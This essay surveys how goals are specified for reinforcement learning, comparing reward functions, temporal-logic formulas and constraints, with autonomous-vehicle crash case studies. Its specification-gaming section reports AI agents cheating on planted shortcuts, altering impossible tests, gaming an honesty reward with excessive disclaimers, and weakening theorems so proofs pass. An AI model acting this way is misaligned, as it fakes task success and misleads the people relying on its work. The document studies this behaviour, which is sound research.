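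The first four axioms, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, guarantee a utility for every whole history. The reward for a step can then be the amount by which the step raises the utility, but computing it may require remembering everything that came before. The fifth axiom removes the need for this memory. The dock task violates this axiom because the robot should do nothing at B if it unloaded at A, but unload at B if it did nothing at A. Multiplying one preference by two different discounts between 0 and 1 cannot produce two opposite preferences.

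*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats this theorem as settling the hypothesis. Abel and Ho are more cautious, because the theorem also depends on how one defines a preference between policies. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as better if, from some time on, its histories are always preferable, but Abel and Ho note that other definitions are possible. They also point out that a reward has no meaning apart from the preferences it represents. For example, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the goal the same.

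The hypothesis is therefore true of goals that obey the axioms, but some common safety requirements violate them. For example, a designer who would refuse even the smallest increase in risk, however much time it saved, violates the continuity axiom. The junction example shows what happens when a reward function has to stand in for such a requirement.

### Rewards at the junction

Suppose the junction robot receives +10 for passing safely, −1 for each reading and −100 for meeting the hazard, without discounting. Let pₖ be its probability of passing safely if it waits for a lead of k, and nₖ the average number of readings this takes. With a penalty of C for the hazard, the expected total reward is

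V(k) = 10 · pₖ − C · (1 − pₖ) − nₖ

Each reading moves the count towards the true side by 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 on average, so nₖ = k(2pₖ − 1) / 0.7. We only need to consider policies that wait for a fixed lead, because the lead determines the belief and the penalties for past readings are the same whatever the robot does next.

| Lead | Risk of meeting the hazard | Average readings | Value with a penalty of 100 | Value with a penalty of 1,000 |
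|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 1.0 | −7.5 | −142.5 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 2.7 | 4.0 | −23.2 |
| 3 | 0.55% | 4.2 | **5.2** | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.097% | 5.7 | 4.2 | **3.3** |
| 5 | 0.017% | 7.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

With a penalty of 100, the best policy waits for a lead of three and has a risk of 0.55 per cent. Increasing the penalty to 1,000 raises the best lead to four and lowers the risk to 0.097 per cent. A lead of three is best for penalties between about 53 and 316, and a lead of four is best from there to about 1,792.

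No finite penalty brings the risk to zero. Each reading reduces the robot's reward, so if it never passes, its total reward falls without limit. Passing at some finite lead is therefore always better, and every such pass carries some risk. A larger penalty lowers that risk, but at some point the robot's designers have to specify how many more readings they would accept for a further reduction.

The risk under a given penalty also depends on the sensor. If readings are right 80 per cent of the time instead of 85, a penalty of 100 still makes a lead of three best, but the risk rises to 1.5 per cent. To reach a satisfaction probability of 0.99, a designer would have to raise the penalty above 144. A change of sensor may therefore require a new reward function to enforce the same formula, F exit, with the same threshold of 0.99.

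### What a formula cannot rank

The reward function penalizes each reading, which gives the robot a reason to stop taking them at the junction, where F exit has no best policy. A formula with a deadline limits the number of readings, but it treats one reading and nine as equally good if both meet the deadline. It also treats a light scrape and a full-speed collision as the same violation unless the designer writes separate formulas for them.

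Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) prove this in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, which compares 17 ways of specifying an objective by the policy orderings each can express. An LTL formula is either true or false of a run. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy produces exactly one run, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0 or 1. No formula can therefore rank three such policies strictly from best to worst, whereas a Markov reward can give them values of 3, 2 and 1.

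A tiny change to a policy changes its discounted reward only slightly, but can change its probability of satisfying a formula from one to zero. A robot that never touches the hazard satisfies G ¬hazard, but one that touches it with probability one in a billion at every step almost surely violates the formula on an endless run. Discounted rewards cannot reproduce this jump, even if they depend on a finite memory of the past.

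So neither language can express everything the other can. Abel and Ho's table of goal languages lists temporal logic as more expressive than Markov rewards, but the work it cites for this is about reward machines, which combine an automaton with numerical rewards. Subramani and colleagues show that this ranking is wrong for a single LTL formula. They compare only policies that choose actions based on the current state alone, so some of their results may not hold for policies with memory, which the junction robot needs.

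### Translating a formula without knowing the probabilities

A learner usually does not know the transition probabilities, so a reward that stands in for a formula has to work whatever they are. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) call a translation optimality-preserving if, for all transition probabilities, every policy that is best for the reward is also best for the formula. They prove that no such translation into discounted rewards exists for "eventually reach the goal" or for "always stay safe".

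Their proof uses a choice between two routes. Suppose a robot can leave a building by a corridor or wait at an automatic door:

1. If the corridor always leads out and the door never opens, the corridor is the only way out. The reward must then give the corridor a higher value, by some margin.
2. Now let the door open with a tiny probability at each step, and let the corridor fail with a tiny probability. The early steps dominate a discounted sum, and during those steps the waiting robot almost always experiences the same things as before. The corridor therefore keeps its higher value.
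3. But the door now leads out with probability one and the corridor does not, so the best policy for the formula is to wait.

The designer cannot adjust the reward between steps 1 and 2 without knowing the probabilities. The argument holds even for rewards that depend on the entire history.

Suppose the corridor works with probability 0.95, the door opens with probability 0.001 at each step, and the robot receives a reward of 1 when it gets out. With a discount factor of 0.99, the corridor is worth 0.94 and the door only 0.09. Waiting at the door is better only when the discount factor exceeds about 0.99995. If the door opened with probability 0.000001 at each step, the discount factor would have to exceed about 0.99999995.

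Many practical methods rely on this fact. Alur and colleagues describe several that turn any LTL formula into rewards and are correct for every discount factor close enough to one. How close it must be depends on the unknown probabilities, so users pick a large value without being able to check that it is large enough. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a method with the same problem. The method has an optimality guarantee, but its discount factor rests on assumptions about the unknown environment.

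### Why "always safe" cannot be learned from a fixed number of samples

A learner could avoid rewards and learn directly from the formula. The usual standard for such a learner is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. In the version Alur and colleagues use, the learner keeps producing policies, and with a chosen confidence, at most N of them are more than ε worse than the best policy. N may depend on ε, the confidence, the formula, and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards.

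Alur and colleagues prove that none exists for safety. Suppose a robot must choose one of two patrol routes and follow it forever. One route is safe. On the other, the robot enters the hazard with probability δ on each lap, so it will almost surely do so eventually. The learner does not know which route is which.

For any N, some δ is small enough that the learner will most likely see identical data in both cases. Suppose N is one million and δ is one in 20 million. Even if all two million practice laps are on the dangerous route, the probability of no slip is 0.90. A policy that is nearly optimal in one case is bad in the other, so the learner cannot be right in both.

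As with the endless series of junctions, a slip probability missing from the model, however small, can reduce the probability of staying safe from one to zero. But with discounted rewards, the model's best policy is still nearly optimal in reality if the model's error is small enough. Alur and colleagues use this contrast to show that step-by-step translations from safety formulas into discounted rewards cannot guarantee that a nearly optimal policy for the reward is nearly optimal for the formula.

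Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) showed in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of initial steps always settles whether it is true. "Reach the exit within ten steps" is finitary, but F exit and G ¬hazard are not. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) extends the learnability result beyond LTL. It shows that an objective is PAC-learnable if, roughly, an algorithm can compute how many initial steps are enough to approximate the objective to any given accuracy.

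A deadline helps because it makes very small risks tolerable. For a patrol of 1,000 laps with an allowed failure probability of 0.01, a slip probability of one in 100,000 per lap is acceptable. By the 3/n bound, about 300,000 laps of a route without a slip give 95 per cent confidence that its slip probability is no higher than that.

Knowledge about the environment can also help. If engineers know that no possible transition has a probability below 0.001, 2,995 clean laps are enough to rule out slipping with 95 per cent confidence, even for an endless patrol. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) notes that existing PAC guarantees for LTL depend on quantities of this kind, such as the smallest transition probability or the expected distance to the goal, which are usually unknown. Its algorithm needs none of them. It works in stages, improving its estimates and giving a PAC guarantee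 at each one. Its policies for reaching a target become optimal in the limit, but it cannot predict how long that will take.

### Reward machines and average reward

A reward machine is a finite automaton that outputs rewards. It has a set of memory states, a rule that updates the memory after each step, and a rule that sets the reward based on the memory and the latest step. If the learner treats the pair of environment state and memory state as its state, the reward is Markov again and standard algorithms apply. A two-state machine that stores the previous choice is enough for the dock task.

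Adding memory alone does not fix the problem with discounting, because the corridor-and-door argument applies to rewards with any amount of memory. Using average reward instead of discounted reward works better. Suppose a reward machine gives 0 per step until the robot reaches the exit and 1 per step from then on. Over an endless run, the average reward is 1 if the robot reaches the exit and 0 if it does not, so the expected average equals the probability of satisfying F exit. For G ¬hazard, the machine gives 1 per step until the robot meets the hazard and 0 afterwards.

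This equality holds for every policy, even if the agent cannot see its full state, as long as whoever assigns the reward can see it. Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer who observes more than the agent does. This is easy to arrange in a simulator, but at a real junction somebody would have to check whether the robot touched the hazard.

A machine that reads only labels such as "dock" cannot express recurrence. Alur and colleagues show that a robot that docks once in a million steps forever satisfies G F dock, but its average reward may be hardly higher than if it never docked. They left open whether a machine that also reads states and actions could express every LTL formula.

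Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, proved that it can. They first show that memory is necessary, with a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. One visit does not affect an average over an endless run, so under a Markov reward a car that never stops there does just as well as one that stops once. Their reward machine works as follows:

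1. It runs the formula's automaton alongside the environment and records every transition it has seen so far.
2. From this record, it identifies sets of states in which the agent could stay forever and satisfy the formula, and fixes one suitable action for each state in them.
3. It pays 1 for each step in such a set, as long as the agent has followed the fixed actions there, and otherwise 0.
4. If the agent deviates, payment stops until a new transition appears in the record.

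The fixed actions prevent an agent from collecting rewards inside a suitable set while looping through a part of it where the formula is never satisfied. Le and colleagues prove that a policy's average reward never exceeds its probability of satisfying the formula. They also prove that, for any given policy, there is a policy whose average reward is at least the given policy's satisfaction probability. Policies that are nearly optimal for the reward are therefore nearly optimal for the formula.

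The machine can be exponentially large, because it has to record which transitions have occurred. If the designers already know which transitions are possible, a machine about the size of the automaton is enough.

Le and colleagues also show how to learn an optimal policy in the limit. In round k, the learner solves a discounted problem with a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, an allowed error of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so almost surely only finitely many rounds fail. From some round on, every policy is therefore optimal, but nobody can tell from the data which round that is.

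These results assume that the agent sees its state. When it does not, the average reward still never exceeds the satisfaction probability, because that part of the proof applies to every policy. But earning the full reward requires a particular action in each state, so if the agent cannot tell two states apart, the policy that maximizes the reward may satisfy the formula with lower probability than the best policy for the formula. The rewards that Zhou and colleagues base on winning supports address this problem.

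An average over an endless run is also unaffected by anything that happens only a finite number of times. If the reward for getting through the junction is averaged this way, the robot has no reason to prefer four readings to 4,000.

### Discounting only the successes

Eventual discounting still sums discounted rewards but applies the discount only at steps with a positive reward, so waiting between rewards does not reduce the sum. In the corridor and door example, the door is worth 1 and the corridor 0.95, as the formula requires, for any discount factor.

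The discount factor still matters for recurrence. Suppose a robot earns 1 each time it docks and can choose between two docks. At the first, the robot has a 2 per cent chance of breaking down permanently on each visit, so it will almost surely stop docking eventually. The second is open with probability 0.3, in which case the robot can return there forever. The probability of satisfying G F dock is 0 for the first dock and 0.3 for the second.

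| Discount factor per visit | Value of the first dock | Value of the second dock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 33.6 | 30 |
| 0.999 | 47.7 | 300 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy for the reward violates the formula with probability one. A factor of 0.999 corrects this, but a smaller risk of breakdown would require a factor even closer to one. Le and colleagues point out that eventual discounting, like the other translations into discounted rewards, preserves the best policy only if the designer chooses a suitable discount factor, which requires knowing the transition probabilities.

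### Constraints on expected cost

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the requirement separate from the reward. The agent maximises expected reward among policies whose expected cost stays within a budget. If the cost is 1 for meeting the hazard and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of meeting it, so the designer can limit that probability to 0.01 by setting the budget to 0.01.

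An ordinary reward function cannot express the goal "succeed with at least this probability, and beyond that it makes no difference". Subramani and colleagues prove this even for rewards that assign an arbitrary number to each whole run. If such a reward makes a successful run worth more than a failed one, then a higher probability of success is worth more even above the threshold.

At the junction, the robot should take as few readings as possible on average while keeping its risk to at most 1 per cent. The best policy chooses at random before each run, waiting for a lead of two in 18 per cent of runs and a lead of three in the rest. Its risk is then exactly 1 per cent, and it takes 3.95 readings on average, compared with 4.24 if it always waits for three. No penalty makes this policy the only optimal one. At a penalty of about 53, a lead of two, a lead of three and every mixture of them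 have the same value, and at any other penalty the mixture is not optimal.

The budget also specifies the same risk when the sensor changes. With a sensor accuracy of 80 per cent, the best policy mixes leads of three and four, and the risk is still 1 per cent. The learner can find the new mixture without the designer having to choose a new penalty.

Constraints lie outside the reward hypothesis as Bowling and colleagues formalise it. Their small example is a constrained objective that violates both independence and continuity. Violating independence has practical consequences at the junction. With a risk budget of 1 per cent, a robot that always waits for a lead of two breaks the constraint, because its risk is 3.0 per cent. Suppose three quarters of the robot's trips go through corridors without hazards, and the budget applies to the average over all trips. Waiting for a lead of two then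 carries an average risk of only 0.76 per cent, so the constraint allows it, and it takes fewer readings than waiting for three. Anyone standing at the junction would face three times the intended risk, although nothing there has changed. To prevent this, the designer has to set the budget for each time the robot passes a junction, not for the average trip.

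## Errors in the specification itself

A policy can maximise its reward, or satisfy its formula with probability one, and still do something nobody wanted. The proofs and learning guarantees described so far take the specification as given, so they cannot reveal errors in it. Better optimisation can make the behaviour worse, because a more thorough search is more likely to find something the designers forgot to rule out.

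### Specification gaming

An agent games its specification when it meets the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. This definition follows *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a paper on AI agents that cheat in tests of their hacking skills. When the objective is a reward, researchers also call this reward hacking or reward gaming.

Suppose the junction robot's designers detect contact with the hazard through a bumper switch and subtract 100 whenever the switch closes. If the robot can scrape past the hazard at an angle that doesn't press the switch, it may learn to pass immediately, on either side, and always collect the full 10. The reward function therefore favours scraping past over the best policy the designers had in mind, which averages only 5.2 because readings reduce its reward and it occasionally hits the hazard.

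Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, measured how often AI agents based on language models take such shortcuts. They tested nine agents in ten categories of task. Most tasks combine three things:

- an expectation of honest work, which the instructions or the context make clear;
- a planted clue that leads to a shortcut;
- a defined action that counts as cheating.

In one task, the agent has to use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, and the prompt tells it to aim for the highest score it can. The image's metadata include the path of a file that contains the exact coordinates. Trying to read the file counts as cheating, but noticing the path does not. In nine of the ten categories, the score is the percentage of runs or tasks with a cheating attempt. The tenth measures how far an agent shifts its probability estimates towards the user's views. The overall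 rate is the average of all ten scores.

| Agent | Mathematical research | Visual tasks | Board games | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 10% | 0% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 70% | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95% | 100% | 82% | 72% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 78% |

These four agents include the lowest and the highest overall rates. Telling agents not to cheat, or to submit their own work, could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work. In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's designs and then opened the file in its next step. Cheating also fell sharply when Phan and colleagues changed the goal of an existing chess task from beating the best chess algorithms to demonstrating chess ability with other players.

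Because the researchers planted the opportunities to cheat, these rates do not measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low score means only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planned. Cheating rates also vary widely by task. *Every Model Cheats* cites earlier figures from the evaluation group METR, in which frontier models gamed their objective in 0.7 per cent of runs on a general set of tasks and in over 30 per cent on research engineering tasks.

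Deciding what counts as cheating is also difficult. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this problem by altering coding tasks so that no honest solution can pass the tests, and it found that stronger models generally cheated more. Phan and colleagues object that an agent may respond to contradictory tests by openly repairing them, which is not cheating.

Testing a finished model does not show which training reward taught it to cheat. Phan and colleagues mention a more direct case, in which Anthropic rolled back a training run after agents learned, among other things, to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

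### Vacuous satisfaction

Formulas have a similar problem. The requirement "whenever the robot reaches goal 2, it later reaches goal 1" becomes G (G2 → F G1), where G2 and G1 stand for the two goals. An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so a robot that never reaches goal 2 satisfies the formula. Verification researchers call this vacuous satisfaction.

Satisfying a rule because its trigger never occurs is harmless when the agent cannot influence the trigger. "Whenever the fire alarm sounds, the robot goes to the exit" should be true on a day without an alarm. But a robot that chooses its own route can satisfy the rule about the goals by avoiding goal 2, and a robot that can disconnect the alarm can satisfy the exit rule by disconnecting it.

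The grid benchmark of Zhou and colleagues includes the formula about the two goals and adds a ban on traps. The table compares the scores for this task with those for two other tasks on the same grids. All the scores are lower bounds from the search described earlier.

| Grid | Reach goal 1, avoid traps | Revisit goal 1 forever, avoid traps | After goal 2, reach goal 1; avoid traps |
|---|---|---|---|
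| 10 × 10 | 0.689 | 0.726 | 1.000 |
| 50 × 50 | 0.334 | 0.530 | 1.000 |
| 100 × 100 | 0.272 | 0.308 | 1.000 |
| 120 × 120 | 0.000 | 0.058 | 1.000 |

Vacuous satisfaction probably explains the last column. A run that visits goal 2 and satisfies the formula must also reach goal 1 and avoid the traps. So if a policy satisfies the formula with probability one, its probability of visiting goal 2 cannot exceed the highest achievable probability of reaching goal 1 safely. On the largest grid, the best policy the search found for goal 1 succeeds with probability 0.058. If no policy does better, at least 94 per cent of the runs behind the perfect score never visit goal 2. This argument is not a proof, because the search misses some policies and a better one may well exist.

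The computing time supports the same explanation. The search took about a quarter of a second for this formula on every grid, compared with 24 to 184 seconds for the other two tasks. With 30,000 simulations per planning step, that is about eight microseconds per simulation, which is long enough for a Python program to recognise a winning support and stop, but too short to simulate a robot crossing a large grid. The robot therefore probably started in a winning support. The planner recognises only supports between which the agent can move back and forth forever, and this robot can move left, right and down but not up. The certified policy probably keeps it in its starting row, so it never reaches goal 2 unless that goal is in the same row.

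All this is an inference, because Zhou and colleagues do not mention vacuity. Their score is correct, but it is not evidence that the method can plan a route from goal 2 to goal 1.

A reward can have the same flaw. If the robot loses a point each time it visits goal 2 without then visiting goal 1, it can avoid losing points by never visiting goal 2.

### What counts as a pedestrian

In a model, the labels of each state are given, but software on a real vehicle has to decide from sensor data whether the proposition "pedestrian" is true. Connecting a proposition to what it is supposed to describe is called grounding, and a formula is only as reliable as the grounding of its propositions.

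On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle with an automated driving system developed by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows how the system labelled her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
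|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

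The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never labelled her a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, this was because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the system was not designed to account for jaywalkers. Each time the label changed, the software also discarded the record of her earlier positions. It repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object, although she was walking steadily across the road.

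The NTSB did not analyse the software in terms of temporal logic, but one can evaluate a formula on this timeline. The system never labelled anything ahead as a pedestrian, so by its own labels the run vacuously satisfied the rule "whenever a pedestrian is ahead, brake". By the same labels, it also satisfied "never hit a pedestrian", even at impact. A proof that the software obeyed either formula could therefore have been correct.

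Replacing "pedestrian" with "any object in the car's path" would have helped only a limited amount, because the system also had to predict where the object was going. It first placed the pedestrian partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, and planned to steer around her. When it placed her fully in the lane, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid her within its braking limits. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop, calculated from the limits the NTSB gives. A correct prediction at that point would have left enough room.

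The emergency rule made things worse. When the system detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second to check for a false alarm and give the human operator time to act. After that, it braked hard only if doing so could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The software followed this rule as designed, so proving that it did would not have made the car safer.

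The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor, so mislabelling was only part of the explanation. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to consider that pedestrians may cross anywhere, and to brake in an emergency even when braking can only reduce the impact. In Uber's simulation, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided her.

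The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a more recent case, in which a person evaluated a proposition for a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026, the car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. The car then sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hit. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

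In Tempe, the design did not properly account for a person crossing where she did. In Austin, the question covered exactly the right condition, but the answer was wrong, so rewriting the traffic rule would not have prevented the error. Waymo had announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles a month earlier. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November. The inquiry is examining whether the recall worked, according to Chen's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026).

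Statistical bounds on perception errors do not help with a kind of scene that nobody thought to include in the test data.

### Ways to find and repair the errors

A vacuity check replaces part of a formula with something stronger and tests whether the policy still satisfies the new formula. In G (G2 → F G1), replacing "F G1" with "false" gives G ¬G2. If the policy satisfies this, it never reaches goal 2, so the rule about goal 1 never applies. For a finite-state controller, the designer can compute the probability of ever reaching goal 2 from the same Markov chain with little extra computation. If visits to goal 2 are part of the task, the designer can add F G2 to the formula.

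The same check can expose some grounding errors. If testers send a person across the road and "pedestrian" never becomes true in the car's log, the label is wrong, even though the car has obeyed every rule about pedestrians. However, the check only catches errors in cases that testers think to try, and they may not think of a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk.

Engineers can also review counterexamples, the runs that a model checker returns because they violate the formula. If a counterexample looks acceptable, the formula is too strict. This happened with ACAS X, where the first analysis rejected many advisories that the system could safely have corrected later. But a formula that is too weak accepts bad runs, so they never appear as counterexamples. To find them, engineers have to look at runs that satisfy the formula. On the grid, a single run would probably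 have shown a robot moving left and right without going near goal 2.

Automated refinement addresses a different problem. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, which helps agents learn from specifications that are correct but too coarse. It works with a language that builds every task from reach-avoid steps. When the learned policy for a step succeeds less often than the user requires, AutoSpec tries four changes in turn:

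1. Shrink the target to the part that successful runs have reached, and remove from the safe region the places where runs have failed.
2. Add a waypoint between the start and the target.
3. Shrink the set of starting states to those from which the agent has succeeded.
4. Add an alternative path to the target.

In one example, a robot crosses nine rooms, passing through an intermediate region that contains a trap. AutoSpec detects that runs through part of this region fail and excludes that part, which makes the task easier to learn.

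Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies AutoSpec's refined specification also satisfies the original. This keeps refinement from weakening the user's requirement, but it also prevents AutoSpec from repairing a requirement that is wrong. If the original names the wrong door, the refined version leads the robot to that door more reliably. AutoSpec also refines a specification only when a policy scores too low, so a task that the agent satisfies trivially would never trigger it. Its specification language reduces this risk by requiring every task to include a target to reach.

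Language models can draft formulas from ordinary instructions, but a draft that the software accepts may still have the wrong meaning. For example, missing or wrong formulas caused RoboGuard's remaining failures. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of graduate-level mathematics in which 89.5 per cent of an AI agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the original. In another study, language models wrote program specifications that left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. Language models acting as judges missed a quarter of these failures.

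Tolmach and Klaus also point out that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the theorem, for instance by adding an assumption that nothing satisfies, which makes the specification vacuous. Letting the same agent write both the specification and the proof is therefore risky unless someone else reviews the specification.

### Whether people can audit a formula

*STL* (2023) tested how well people can use temporal logic to validate a system's behaviour. It found little evidence for the claim, often made by supporters of formal specifications, that people can read and check them. It concludes that such specifications are not inherently interpretable to humans, and that experts in formal methods are overconfident about how interpretable the specifications are. Most of the literature it reviewed cited no human experiments.

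*Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied why people misunderstand LTL. It warns that a formula can pass the usual automatic checks and still be wrong because its author misunderstood the logic. For example, a vacuity check would not catch someone writing F G dock, "eventually stay at the dock", when they meant G F dock, "keep returning to the dock".

Even specialists make mistakes when they translate between formulas and prose, and the paper by Zhou and colleagues contains three. Its appendix swaps the two goals when describing the formula about them, and explains "eventually stay at C" as staying at A. The main text states that every run that reaches goal 1 safely also revisits it forever, but the implication goes the other way. These may be slips in writing, and they do not affect the results, because the software works from the formulas. But a reviewer who read only the prose would have approved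 different requirements from the ones the software used.

Neither of the two studies of human readers compared formulas with reward functions, so they do not show that rewards are easier to audit. A reward function can be short and still hard to interpret. A reader who sees the rewards +10, −1 and −100 at the junction has to solve the model to learn that the best policy will meet the hazard in 0.55 per cent of runs. With a formula that has a threshold of 0.99, the reader can see the acceptable risk directly.

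The stronger argument for formulas is that a reviewer can test them on examples. A program can determine whether any described run satisfies a formula, and the reviewer only has to judge whether that answer is right. For G (G2 → F G1), four runs are enough to show most of what the formula means:

| Run | Satisfies the formula? |
|---|---|
| Never visits goal 2 | Yes |
| Visits goal 1, then goal 2, then neither again | No |
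| Visits goal 2 five times, then goal 1 once | Yes |
| Visits goal 2 and goal 1 alternately forever | Yes |

A reviewer who objects to the first row has found the vacuity problem. One who objects to the third wanted a separate visit to goal 1 after each visit to goal 2, which requires a different formula. Examples help less with a reward function, because the total for one run means little until the reviewer compares it with the totals for other runs and knows how likely each run is. For both formulas and reward functions, the examples must describe what really happened. A reviewer who saw only the labels from the Tempe car would have read about a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and would have had no reason to think the car was about to hit a pedestrian.
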